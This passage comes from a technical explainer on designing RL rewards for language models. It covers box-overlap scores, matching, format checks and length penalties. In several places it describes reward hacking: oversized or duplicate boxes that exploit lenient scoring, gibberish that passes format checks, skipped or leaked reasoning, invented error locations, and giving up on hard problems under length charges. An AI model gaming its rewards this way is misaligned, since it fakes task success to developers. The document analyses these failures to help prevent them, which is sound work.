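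| Predicted box | IoU | Pass mark at 0.5 | DIoU | Yao and colleagues' reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 pixels off | 0.67 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| 5 pixels off | 0.33 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| 12 pixels off | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.54 |
| 50 pixels off | 0 | 0 | −0.68 | 0.43 |
| 100 by 100, same centre | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.61 |

DIoU helps in the cold start because a policy whose boxes all miss can still learn which miss was closest. However, the huge box scores better than a near miss. Its DIoU is −0.19 even if the target is in one of its corners, while a box of the right size that is 12 pixels off gets −0.25. A policy that cannot yet find the target therefore scores higher by drawing a very large box, though it can then raise its score by shrinking the box.

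The high floor in the last column does little harm, since GRPO ignores any constant that the whole group shares.

### Several targets

When an image contains several targets, the program must match predictions to targets before scoring them. One-to-one matching uses each prediction and each target at most once. The Hungarian algorithm finds the set of pairs with the best total score. A greedy method takes the best pair first, then the best of those remaining, which can give a worse total. Suppose prediction P overlaps target A by 0.6 and target B by 0.5, while prediction Q overlaps A by 0.5 and B by 0.04. The greedy method pairs P with A and Q with B, for a total of 0.64. The Hungarian algorithm pairs P with B and Q with A, for a total of 1.

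An unmatched target is a miss, and an unmatched prediction is surplus. Whether either affects the score depends on what the program divides by. Suppose an image has four targets and every matched box has an IoU of 0.8.

| Model's output | Total divided by number of targets | Total divided by number of predictions | Total divided by the larger number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 matched boxes | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
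| 2 matched boxes | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 4 matched and 16 surplus boxes | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Dividing by the number of targets measures recall, the share of targets that the model found. Surplus boxes then don't lower the score, and each one might hit a target, so the best strategy is to mark everything. Recall by area has the same flaw, since a box around the whole image always scores 1. In Yao and colleagues' results, the base model's boxes covered 77% of the average tumour's area before training, but only 4% of the area inside the boxes was tumour (both measured against the box drawn around the tumour). Supervised training reduced coverage to 48% and raised the share of the boxes' area that was tumour to 49%. Judged by recall alone, the model got worse, but its average IoU rose from 4% to 35%.

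*Stockmark-Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni-JapanDocReader* (Chen, Aida et al., 2026) uses a recall-based reward for a model that converts Japanese documents into structured data. The program greedily matches predicted and true page elements of the same class, such as text blocks or tables, by position and divides their total score by the number of true elements. If elements were compared in list order instead, one missing element near the top would misalign everything after it. Overlap has a weight of only 0.10, but an unmatched element also scores zero for its text or table content, so location affects the reward much more than the 0.10 weight alone would.

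Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the reward mostly does not penalize surplus elements, and they suggest adding a penalty as a later refinement. The exception is a page with no tables, where the model receives the full table score for reporting none and zero for reporting any. The first false table on such a page therefore lowers the reward by 0.20, the whole weight of the table term, while a tenth false text block on a page of text does not directly lower it.

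Zeng and colleagues' reward has the opposite weakness. It averages each predicted box's best IoU with any true region, without one-to-one matching. A separate term adds 0.5 for predicting the right number of regions. If a document has three forged regions, a policy could draw the same accurate box three times around one of them and receive the full reward for both overlap and number. Nothing in their results suggests that the policy learned to do this, but one-to-one matching would rule it out.

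### A reward in full: Structured Defect Grounding

Sometimes the correct answer is that there is nothing to point to. IoU is then zero divided by zero, so the designer has to choose a score for an empty answer. Zhang and colleagues' Structured Defect Grounding trains a model with 4 billion parameters to list the defects in an AI-generated image. For each defect, the model gives a box, a type, a description and an importance from 1 to 100. An output in the wrong format scores −1, and any other output earns

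R = 0.6 · location + 0.25 · description + 0.15 · importance

For location, the Hungarian algorithm matches predicted boxes to true ones. Each matched pair contributes its DIoU, and each unmatched box, whether missed or surplus, contributes −0.5. The location score is the sum of these values divided by the number of predicted boxes or true boxes, whichever is larger. The description score is the cosine similarity s between the embeddings of the two descriptions, rescaled as (s − 0.5)/0.4 and clipped to between 0 and 1. The importance score falls from 1 to 0 as the error grows from 0 to 50 points.

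Suppose the model finds an image's only defect with a DIoU of 0.5, a description similarity of 0.8 and an importance that is 10 points off. The three scores are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.8, and the reward is 0.30 + 0.19 + 0.12 = 0.61.

Special location scores apply when either list is empty. The possible scores for one uncertain defect, again assuming a DIoU of 0.5 for a hit, are as follows.

| | Model reports a box | Model reports nothing |
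|---|---|---|
| The image has one defect | 0.5 | −0.8 |
| The image is clean | −0.3 | 0.3 |

If the probability of a defect is p, reporting a box scores 0.5p − 0.3(1 − p) on average, and reporting nothing scores −0.8p + 0.3(1 − p). Reporting is better when 1.3p > 0.6(1 − p), or when p is above about 32%. If the penalty for a false alarm on a clean image were 0.5, as it is for a surplus box elsewhere, the threshold would be 38%. With the actual penalty of 0.3, even a box with a DIoU of 0 is worth reporting when p is above 43%. The description and importance terms add reward only for matched boxes, so they further lower the threshold for the whole reward.

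Adding a second box requires more confidence. If the model has already found one defect with a DIoU of 0.5, a surplus box reduces the location score from 0.5 to (0.5 − 0.5)/2 = 0. Missing a real second defect has the same effect, so the confidence threshold for adding the box is 50%.

These thresholds maximise the average reward, but GRPO's normalisation changes them. Suppose half the rollouts for an image report a box and half report nothing. On a defective image their scores are 0.5 and −0.8, and on a clean image they are −0.3 and 0.3. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns the higher score in each pair into +1 and the lower into −1, so the gap is no longer larger on the defective image. If the policy could not tell the two kinds of image apart, the threshold would move from 32% to 50%. Real groups contain boxes of varying quality, so the actual threshold is hard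 to predict.

About 75% of the images in Zhang and colleagues' dataset have at least one defect, so both thresholds favour reporting a defect when the model is unsure. Consistent with this, the model correctly reported no visual flaws on 70% of the images without any after supervised training alone, but on 56% after reinforcement learning. For departures from the prompt, the figure fell from 80% to 73%. Zhang and colleagues did not test other values for the empty answer, so the scoring rule is a plausible but unproven cause.

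### What the location reward adds

The models learned to locate things mostly through supervised training, and reinforcement learning added a little. The table compares location scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, with and without each stage or reward.

| System and target | Comparison | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues, anatomy | Supervised training, then reinforcement learning added | Mean IoU | 71.2 | 72.0 |
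| Yao and colleagues, tumours | Same | Mean IoU | 35.4 | 38.2 |
| Zeng and colleagues, forged text | Grounding reward removed from the full system | Mean IoU | 28.6 | 32.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, visual flaws | Supervised training, then reinforcement learning added | Box F1 at 0.5 | 25.5 | 26.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues, departures from the prompt | Same | Box F1 at 0.5 | 37.6 | 38.7 |

Yao and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the location term. Their reward for drawing boxes consists only of format and CIoU, and every output was already readable after supervised training, which left little for the format term to improve. However, the model had also gone through two earlier rounds of reinforcement learning on measurement tasks, which may have contributed to the results.

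Zeng and colleagues directly tested the effect of removing their grounding reward, which scores the location of regions, their number and the verdict. Without it, the mean IoU was only one point above the 27.6 that supervised training alone achieved. The three scores together therefore account for most of the gain from reinforcement learning, but the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributes.

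Zhang and colleagues changed the whole reward at once. Their reinforcement learning run took about 36 hours on 16 GPUs, compared with 2 hours for supervised training. It gained about one point of F1 but produced more false alarms. However, there was not much room for improvement, since the people who redrew the boxes scored only 27.8 and 40.9.

### Text and reasoning steps

When the target is a single line or step, IoU is either 1 or 0. A tolerance window also gives credit for answers close to the label, such as those within one step. This is often fair, because experts disagree about where an error begins. In a pilot study by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators marked the first false step in 18 physics solutions. Pairs of annotators chose the same step 43% of the time and came within one step of each other 64% of the time.

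A window also makes lucky guesses more common. In a ten-step argument, a random guess finds the wrong step 10% of the time. With a window of one step on each side, it succeeds about 28% of the time, averaged over all positions of the error. A location score therefore means little without the score for random guessing as a comparison.

Yeadon and colleagues made this comparison for eight language models that had to find the first false step. They calculated a skill score, (L − C)/(1 − C), where L is the model's success rate and C is the rate it would have if it flagged the same solutions but chose the steps at random. A score of 0 means chance performance and 1 means perfect performance. The chance rates below follow from their published results.

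| Condition | Window | Success rate | Chance rate | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reference answer | Exact step | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| No reference answer | Within one step | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Correct answer supplied | Exact step | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Correct answer supplied | Within one step | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

The wider window raises the success rate by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models' skill barely changes. The chance rate is higher when the models have the correct answer, because they then flag more solutions and have more opportunities to be right by accident. Random placement is a lenient baseline. The models tended to flag early steps, and a baseline that also favored early steps would be harder to beat.

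Boxes need a similar baseline, because large targets are easy to hit by chance. Yao and colleagues simulated 100 random boxes for each test image, and the boxes' precision and F1 rose with target size. If a model does better on large organs than on small ones, part of the difference may be due to chance.

Subtracting the chance rate from a training reward changes nothing if every rollout names a step, because rollouts for a prompt share a chance rate and GRPO removes it. The subtraction matters when some rollouts report no error. On a faulty ten-step argument with a window of one step on either side, a random guess earns 0.28 on average, while "no error" earns 0. Unless false alarms on sound arguments are penalized enough to offset this, the policy learns to name a step every time.

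Models can also invent an error location to fit a verdict. Yeadon and colleagues gave seven of the models 50 sound solutions along with a wrong answer that the prompt said was known to be correct. The share of solutions flagged as faulty rose by 58 percentage points, and 83% of the new flags pointed to a step in the working rather than the conclusion. Asking a model to locate an error doesn't ensure that it checks the argument, so the reward has to compare the location with a trusted label.

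## Scoring whether the output has the required format

A program can compare a box or step number with its label only if it can find that value in the output. A format term may require the model to put its answer in a marked place so that the verifier can extract the answer. It may enforce a schema, such as valid JSON for a tool call, because the software receiving the output would otherwise fail. It may also require the model to write out its reasoning before it answers.

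A separate reward term is often unnecessary for making the answer extractable. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) trains base models, which have had no instruction training, and rewards only an exact match between the reference answer and the text inside a pair of answer tags. A correct answer outside the tags scores 0, so the model learns to use them from the correctness reward alone. With a suitable prompt, the base model usually produced the right format from the start, and it quickly learned to do so more reliably.

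### What a simple check misses

Many developers use a text pattern to check that the output contains reasoning. The output must begin with the tag that opens the reasoning, contain that tag only once, and close it before starting anything else. A stricter check also requires a pair of answer tags right after the reasoning, and the output must end there. Neither check evaluates the content of the reasoning.

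| Output for a question whose answer is B | Simple check | Stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning, then B | Pass | Pass |
| Nothing between the reasoning tags, then B | Pass | Pass |
| "The answer is B" between the reasoning tags, then B | Pass | Pass |
| Full reasoning, then B, then a page of gibberish | Pass | Fail |
| Reasoning written before the reasoning tags, then B | Fail | Fail |

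Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) encountered the gibberish case in *Ring-Zero* when they trained a 104-billion-parameter base model under a rule that required only the reasoning tags. Outputs grew rapidly while the reward stayed flat, and the raw text showed that the model was adding endless garbled text after its answer. The stricter rule, which gave credit only to rollouts that stopped properly, prevented this. They then used it for a trillion-parameter model.

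### Penalizing skipped reasoning in medical questions

Catching empty or token reasoning takes more than a pattern. Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, worked on multiple-choice medical questions, where earlier training runs had produced models that put the bare answer inside the reasoning tags or wrote their reasoning outside them. Their reward is

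R = 1.0 · answer − 0.5 · leak − 0.3 · preamble

The answer score is 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. For the leak penalty, a program computes the cosine similarity between embeddings of the reasoning text and of stock phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the highest similarity exceeds a threshold, that similarity becomes the penalty. The preamble penalty is a fixed amount for writing too many words before the reasoning tags.

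Suppose the reasoning is a single sentence that names the answer, with a similarity of 0.7. If the answer is wrong, the reward is −1 − 0.35 = −1.35. The published formula doesn't cover a correct answer in the wrong format, but if its answer score is also 1, the reward is 0.65. A model that reasons properly gets 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so skipping the reasoning lowers the reward in both cases. But the program compares the whole reasoning block with short phrases, so a leaked answer surrounded by filler might not be penalized.

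Bin Tarek and Beheshti trained two models with 3 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from MedQA, a dataset of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They tested the models on 200 other MedQA questions and 200 health questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. A violation is an output that triggers either penalty.

| Model | MedQA accuracy | MedQA violations | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro violations |
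|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 41% | 3% | 18% | 30% |
| Llama, fine-tuned without the penalties | 41% | 11% | 20% | 32% |
| Llama, with the penalties | 42% | 6% | 15% | 36% |
| Qwen, original | 10% | 60% | 12% | 57% |
| Qwen, fine-tuned without the penalties | 34% | 23% | 19% | 45% |
| Qwen, with the penalties | 40% | 5% | 19% | 20% |

Qwen's violations fell sharply on both tests, but Llama's fell only on the familiar questions. On the unfamiliar questions, this version of Llama had the lowest accuracy and the most violations of the three. With 200 questions, the standard error of an accuracy near 40% is about 3.5 points, so the differences in Llama's MedQA accuracy are too small to distinguish from noise.

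It is also unclear how much of Qwen's improvement comes from the penalties, because the paper describes the middle version as including RLVR in one place and as ordinary supervised fine-tuning in another. If the middle version had no reinforcement learning, comparing it with the version that has penalties measures the effect of reinforcement learning as a whole, not the penalties alone.

The same detector that sets the penalties also counts the violations, so a model that only learned to avoid the stock phrases would also show fewer violations. Leaks were also too rare for the leak penalty to make much difference. In a separate test with different thresholds, the overall violation rate fell from 13% to 2%, but at most 1% of outputs had leaks even without the penalties. Almost all of the drop came from fewer outputs with text before the reasoning tags.

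In 150 comparisons, 15 people preferred the penalized Llama model over the original more than five times as often as the reverse for format and clear reasoning. But the detector found more violations in the penalized model on the same kind of question (6% against 3%), which suggests that the detector measures something different from what people notice.

### Bonus, penalty or validity check

A designer can make the reward depend on format in several ways. A bonus adds a fixed amount for valid output, such as the 0.2 in the earlier photograph example. A penalty gives invalid output a fixed negative score, such as the −1 in Structured Defect Grounding. A validity check sets the whole reward to zero if the output is invalid, as NVIDIA does for its video model.

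| Output | Bonus of 0.2 | Penalty of −1 | Validity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and valid | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct but invalid | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong but valid | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and invalid | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The choice matters most for a model that does not yet follow the format. The next table shows the GRPO advantages for two groups of eight rollouts, one from a model that rarely follows the format and one from a model that usually does.

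| Group | Rollouts | Bonus | Penalty | Validity check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely valid | 2 correct but invalid | +1.71 | −0.38 | 0 |
| | 1 wrong but valid | −0.18 | +2.65 | 0 |
| | 5 wrong and invalid | −0.65 | −0.38 | 0 |
| Usually valid | 3 correct and valid | +1.10 | +1.13 | +1.29 |
| | 4 wrong but valid | −0.99 | −0.38 | −0.77 |
| | 1 correct but invalid | +0.68 | −1.89 | −0.77 |

In the first group, the penalty makes the two correct answers less likely and strongly reinforces a wrong one. The validity check gives no update at all. Only the bonus favours the correct answers, and it does so only if the verifier can find them without the required format. If it can't, they score 0, and the bonus produces exactly the same advantages as the penalty. A bonus for a weak model therefore needs a lenient answer extractor. (A bonus can also crowd out correctness when it is easier to earn.)

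A validity check makes the cold start worse. If 5% of a model's outputs are valid and a tenth of those are correct, only 8% of groups of 16 contain a rewarded rollout. With a bonus for valid outputs, the 56% of groups that contain at least one valid output provide a training signal.

For a model that already follows the format, the validity check is simple and hard to exploit. When every rollout in a group is valid, all three forms give the same advantages. When a rollout breaks the format, the validity check gives it the same reward as a wrong answer, which is reasonable if the receiving software can't use the output anyway, while the penalty gives it a much lower reward.

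*PaddleOCR-VL-1.6* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a validity check in the reward for a Baidu document-reading model that had already had supervised training. The reward is validity × structure × similarity to the reference. Truncated output, runaway repetition and code that a parser can't read score zero. Repairable faults reduce the reward less. If a table's rows have unequal lengths, for example, the structure factor shrinks with the number of edits needed to fix them. A valid table with a similarity of 0.9 and a structure factor of 0.8 would score 0.72. Before training, the team also sampled 16 rollouts for each candidate prompt and dropped prompts on which even the best rollout scored poorly, so the validity check should rarely give every rollout in a group a score of zero.

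### Strict formats and exploration

Some researchers argue that the reward for training base models should have no format term, because it penalizes correct reasoning in the wrong format. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared a reward for correctness alone with one that also gave −1 to any response without the required format, such as an answer in a box. With the penalty, Llama-3.1-8B's responses quickly grew longer without becoming more accurate, and training collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B followed the format from the beginning, but its accuracy later fell and its reasoning became shorter. With correctness alone, Llama-3.1-8B's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 10.6 to 22.0.

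Teaching the format through supervised training first can also lower the peak accuracy the model reaches in reinforcement learning. Zeng and colleagues trained a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model on short worked solutions for 100 or 500 steps before reinforcement learning. Both versions started out more accurate than the model without this training but reached a lower peak, and the 500-step version did worse than the 100-step one. Longer worked solutions might not have this effect.

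Tang and colleagues, however, needed a strict rule to stop the gibberish. They kept a format term throughout the training of their trillion-parameter model, which also began as a base model and scored 89.1% on the 2024 AIME after the first stage. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, also trained from a base model, had a format reward too.

These results don't necessarily conflict. Zeng and colleagues' penalty scores a correct answer in the wrong format below a wrong answer in the right format, which is the problem in the first group above. Tang and colleagues' reward never goes below 0. They also used much larger models, and their rule solved a problem with stopping that the boxed-answer rule does not address. Neither team compared a bonus with a penalty on the same model, so the evidence against harsh penalties for weak base models is stronger than the evidence against format terms in general.

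### A format weight that falls during training

Another option is to pay more for format early in training and less later. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO*, did this for models that call software tools. Their reward is

R = (w_f · format + w_c · correctness + length) / 3

The format weight w_f falls from 3 to 2 during training, while the correctness weight w_c rises from 2 to 3. The format score is 0 or 1. Half of the correctness score is for choosing the right function, and half is for the word overlap between the model's arguments and the reference arguments. The length score is between 0 and 1, so the maximum reward is 2 at both ends of the schedule.

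The schedule gradually reduces the reward for a valid format alone. Suppose a group has one fully correct call, one valid call that is entirely wrong and two invalid calls, all with the same length score. From the start of training to the end, the advantage of the valid but wrong call falls from +0.47 to +0.12, while that of the correct call rises from +1.41 to +1.59.

Once every rollout in a group has a valid format, though, the format weight has no effect, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and so cancels any reward that all the rollouts share. Raising the correctness weight then only makes correctness matter more relative to length. A model that learns the format quickly would therefore benefit little from the schedule.

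No published test isolates the effect of the falling weight. Zhang and colleagues' ablations, which removed or changed one part of the method at a time, covered the error messages that the model sees after a failed call and how often it gets extra training on those failures. As far as the experiments show, the method's gains in tool calling over ordinary GRPO come from that extra training, so they don't show whether the falling weight helps.

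### How far format alone can go

Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, tested rewards that do not use the correct answers. They trained six models on 17,000 mathematics problems with each of three rewards. The first was 1 if the answer was correct. The second was 1 if a symbolic mathematics program accepted the form of the answer, whether or not it was right. The third added a length score to this format score.

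The length score rises from 0 for an empty response to 1 at half the maximum length, then falls to −1 at the maximum. With the maximum set at 3,072 tokens, a valid response earns 2 in total at 1,536 tokens and 0 at 3,072. An invalid response earns at most 0. The table gives the average score on MATH500, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024. The last column gives the format-only gain as a share of the gain from rewarding correct answers.

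| Model | Before training | Correctness | Format only | Format and length | Format-only share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 43.1 | 41.0 | 43.5 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 56.8 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 62.7 | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with extra pretraining | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 | 59% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 13.7 | 101% |
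| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 31.8 | 44% |

For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the format-only run matched the correctness run for about 15 steps, by which point it had made about 85% of the total improvement. By step 100 it had barely improved further, because once nearly every answer had the right format, the format reward provided little further training signal.

Much of the early gain may come from answers becoming readable. In a separate test on MATH500, format-only training raised the share of valid outputs from 87.3% to 96.3% and accuracy from 61.7% to 70.1%. Training on correctness alone raised that share slightly less, to 95.0%, but raised accuracy more, to 74.0%. This supports the *Open-Reasoner-Zero* finding that a correctness reward teaches the format by itself.

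The models also seem to have been able to solve most of these problems before RL training. When Xin and colleagues drew 64 answers per problem from the Qwen model before that training, at least one was correct for 94.0% of MATH500 problems, and none of the three rewards raised that figure by more than half a percentage point.

Adding a length score to the format reward raised the Llama model's average by 5.3 points and Mathstral's by 4.1, but both still scored below the versions trained with a correctness reward. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored higher with format and length than with correctness (56.8 against 53.0), but more than half of that lead comes from two more correct answers on the 30-question AIME. The shape of the length score also mattered. When Xin and colleagues used a reward that kept rising with length, 52.9% of outputs reached the length limit by step 54.

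Qwen2.5 models may have seen some of the test problems in pretraining, so Xin and colleagues also used three tests that they considered uncontaminated. On these, the 7-billion-parameter model's average rose from 5.2 to 14.6 when the reward scored only format, to 16.3 when it scored correctness, and to 18.8 when it scored format and length. Random rewards can also raise Qwen's scores, so they repeated the format-and-length run without the part of GRPO that other researchers had blamed for this. The model still reached 55.0 on the original tests. All the training was on mathematics. Xin and colleagues expect little benefit for a base model that is weak at the task.

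## Charging for length

The length score in those format experiments rewarded longer answers, up to half the token limit. Most designers instead penalize length, to save tokens and limit the growth in answer length that training tends to cause. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics. After GRPO it averaged 39.3% on five tests, compared with 34.4% after supervised training, but its answers were 44% longer. The extra text included both useful reasoning and needless checking.

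Long outputs also run into the length limit set for every training run. A rollout that reaches the limit is cut off before it gives an answer, so the verifier scores it as wrong even if the reasoning was sound. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 30% to 36% when truncated rollouts were excluded from the update.

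### The main formulas

A hard limit is the simplest design. *DLER* (2025) stops every rollout at a target length and gives 0 to any that has not finished. A linear charge subtracts a fixed price c for each of the L tokens in the output:

R = correctness − c · L

*Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) uses a length penalty of α · L/L_max, where L is the output's length and L_max is the maximum length, so an output of maximum length receives a penalty of α.

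The soft overlong penalty in *DAPO* charges nothing until the output comes within B tokens of the maximum, then rises in a straight line:

penalty = (L − (L_max − B)) / B, limited to between 0 and 1

The team set L_max to 20,480 and B to 4,096, so the penalty starts at 16,384 tokens. In this recipe, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1. With the penalty, a correct answer of 18,432 tokens scores 0.5, and one of 20,480 tokens scores 0. Adding the penalty raised the AIME score from 38% to 41%. The team added its techniques one after another, so the gain from the penalty might be larger or smaller in a different recipe. The open-source library TRL includes the penalty as a ready-made function.

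Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, let the user choose the length. Each training prompt ends with a requested number of tokens, drawn at random from 100 to 4,000. There are two versions of the reward:

exact target: R = correctness − α · |target − L|

maximum: R = correctness × clip(α · (target − L) + 0.5, 0, 1)

Here α is 0.0003, and "clip" keeps the value between 0 and 1. Missing an exact target by 500 tokens lowers the reward by 0.15. In the maximum version, a correct answer receives 0.5 if it just meets the limit, 1 if it is at least 1,667 tokens under, and 0 if it is at least 1,667 tokens over. After training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters missed its targets by about 3% on mathematics and by 20–40% on unfamiliar kinds of task. The exact version was about one point less accurate than the same model trained without a length term, while the maximum version matched it. *HyperCLOVA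 X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training a model for about 300 steps with the exact reward and then about 100 with the maximum reward, using limits from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

Kimi k1.5, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a reward that compares each output with the shortest and longest in its group. Wang and colleagues give the formula as

λ = 0.5 − (L − L_shortest) / (L_longest − L_shortest)

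The length term λ is higher for shorter answers and is scaled to the range of lengths in the group. A correct answer gets λ added to its reward. A wrong answer gets λ only when λ is negative, so a short wrong answer earns no bonus. Because of the scaling, the designer doesn't have to guess a suitable length, but small differences in length can change the reward a lot. If the lengths in a group run only from 1,000 to 1,010 tokens, a correct answer of 1,010 tokens scores a full point less than a correct answer of 1,000.

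The table applies each formula to the same group of outputs, which range from 2,000 to 7,000 tokens. Before the length term, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0.

| Design | Correct, 2,000 tokens | Correct, 4,000 | Correct, 7,000 | Wrong, 2,000 | Wrong, 7,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit at 6,000 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear charge, 0.000075 per token | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.48 | −0.15 | −0.53 |
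| Soft penalty from 6,000 to 8,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Exact target of 4,000 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.60 | −0.90 |
| Maximum of 4,000 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Relative to the group | 1.50 | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |

The soft penalty is the same for responses of 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, so it discourages truncation but doesn't reduce ordinary rambling. The exact target deducts 0.6 from a correct answer's reward for being shorter than the target. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a recommendation model, argues that a model can meet such a target by repeating itself.

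### What a price per token does to hard problems

Under a linear charge, the best length depends on how quickly more tokens raise accuracy. Suppose that accuracy after L tokens is

0.9(1 − e^(−L/T))

where T is larger for harder problems. This curve is an assumption. It starts at zero, always rises, and levels off at 90%. With a price c, the expected reward is this accuracy minus c · L, which is highest when one more token adds exactly as much accuracy as it costs. Setting (0.9/T)e^(−L/T) equal to c gives

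L = T ln(0.9 / (cT))

At a price of 0.000075 per token, the results are as follows.

| Difficulty T | Best length | Accuracy at that length | Accuracy at 16,000 tokens, no price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,485 | 82.5% | 90% |
| 4,000 | 4,394 | 60% | 88% |
| 8,000 | 3,244 | 30% | 78% |
| 12,000 | 0 | 0% | 66% |

On the easy problem, the charge cuts token use by 84% and lowers accuracy by 7.5 points, which many developers would accept. At T = 8,000, it lowers accuracy by 48 points. The length that maximizes reward grows with difficulty up to about T = 4,400 and then shrinks. From T = 12,000, the gain in accuracy from even the first token is no larger than the charge for it, so the model maximizes its reward by giving up immediately, even on a problem it could solve two times in three.

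Giving up is the right response if the length penalty reflects what the developer wants. At this rate, using 16,000 tokens loses 1.2 points, more than a correct answer earns. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* penalizes the length of wrong answers too, so that the model doesn't waste tokens on problems beyond its ability. But a developer who sets the penalty to shorten answers to easy problems usually hasn't decided that hard problems are worth so few tokens.

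GRPO can make the pressure to give up stronger than this calculation suggests. If four wrong rollouts have lengths of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, their rewards differ only by the linear length penalty. Dividing by the standard deviation turns these differences into advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. A penalty a hundred times smaller gives the same advantages, so on a problem the policy never solves, even a tiny penalty strongly reinforces the shortest wrong answer. *DAPO* avoids this by discarding groups whose rollouts are all correct or all wrong.

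### What length charges have done in training

The clearest drop in accuracy came from a large per-token penalty on outputs that were already short. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with a linear penalty of 0.005 per token. After 50 steps, the model's average answer on GSM8K had shrunk from 78.4 to 29.4 tokens, and its accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. These figures imply that the average reward still rose, from 0.539 − 0.392 = 0.147 to 0.356 − 0.147 = 0.209, because the penalty shrank by more than accuracy fell.

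Models that write thousands of tokens have more of them to spare. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs (2026)* compares several published models trained from the same 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The table averages its results over the two tests on which the starting model scored lowest and the two on which it scored highest.

| Model | Accuracy, harder tests | Tokens | Accuracy, easier tests | Tokens |
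|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.9 | 13,623 | 91.0 | 5,190 |
| AdaptThink | 45.4 | 11,374 | 89.4 | 3,146 |
| Laser | 44.2 | 4,990 | 90.3 | 2,004 |
| LC-R1 | 42.1 | 7,754 | 87.5 | 2,255 |
| DLER | 42.6 | 3,280 | 92.3 | 1,953 |

As predicted for a hard limit, DLER lost accuracy on the harder tests and gained a little on the easier ones. But the loss was much smaller than the curve implies. DLER lost about 3 points on the harder tests while using 76% fewer tokens, whereas the example at T = 8,000 lost 48 points while using 80% fewer. Further reinforcement learning may have raised DLER's accuracy and hidden part of the loss from the limit. The models also come from different teams with different training data, so the table can't be used to rank the penalties.

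One reason for the small loss is that real accuracy does not always rise with length. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained three models with different penalty strengths, keeping other settings matched. In many comparisons, accuracy peaked at a middle length. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 24.7% on the 2024 AIME with about 6,600 tokens per answer and 19.5% with more than 12,000. The peak was much weaker for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, which did as well or slightly better with no penalty.

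Nohara and colleagues also found that the most common answer among many samples for each problem kept improving as outputs grew longer, even where the average sample got worse. The average sample got worse because the other samples scattered more widely around the most common answer. The assumed curve may therefore suit a system that takes a majority vote better than one that gives a single answer.

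The curve may also not hold for the hardest problems. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, drew 64 answers per question from models they had not yet trained and compared accuracy at different lengths. Length mattered mostly for questions that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, where accuracy was highest near the average length of a correct answer. On harder questions, accuracy was low at every length, so additional tokens helped little. This comparison relies on natural variation in the length of a model's answers, and training a model to think longer might have a different effect. *Balancing the Reasoning Load* (2026) reports that its method made answers to hard problems longer and more accurate.

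DeepSeek trained its main V3.2 model under stricter token limits to reduce cost and delay, while a variant called Speciale used more tokens and scored higher (*DeepSeek-V3.2*, 2025). Willison, in a blog post also titled *DeepSeek-V3.2*, quotes the company's explanation that it trained Speciale with a weaker length penalty. DeepSeek also trained Speciale only on reasoning data, with an added method for proofs, so the penalty doesn't account for the whole difference.

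### When outputs collapse

A length term can also make a policy stop reasoning. Wang and colleagues tested the Kimi reward and a cosine reward, whose length term follows a cosine curve as the output grows. The table gives averages over five tests.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B accuracy | Tokens | Llama-3.1-8B accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 39.3 | 745 | 15.9 | 697 |
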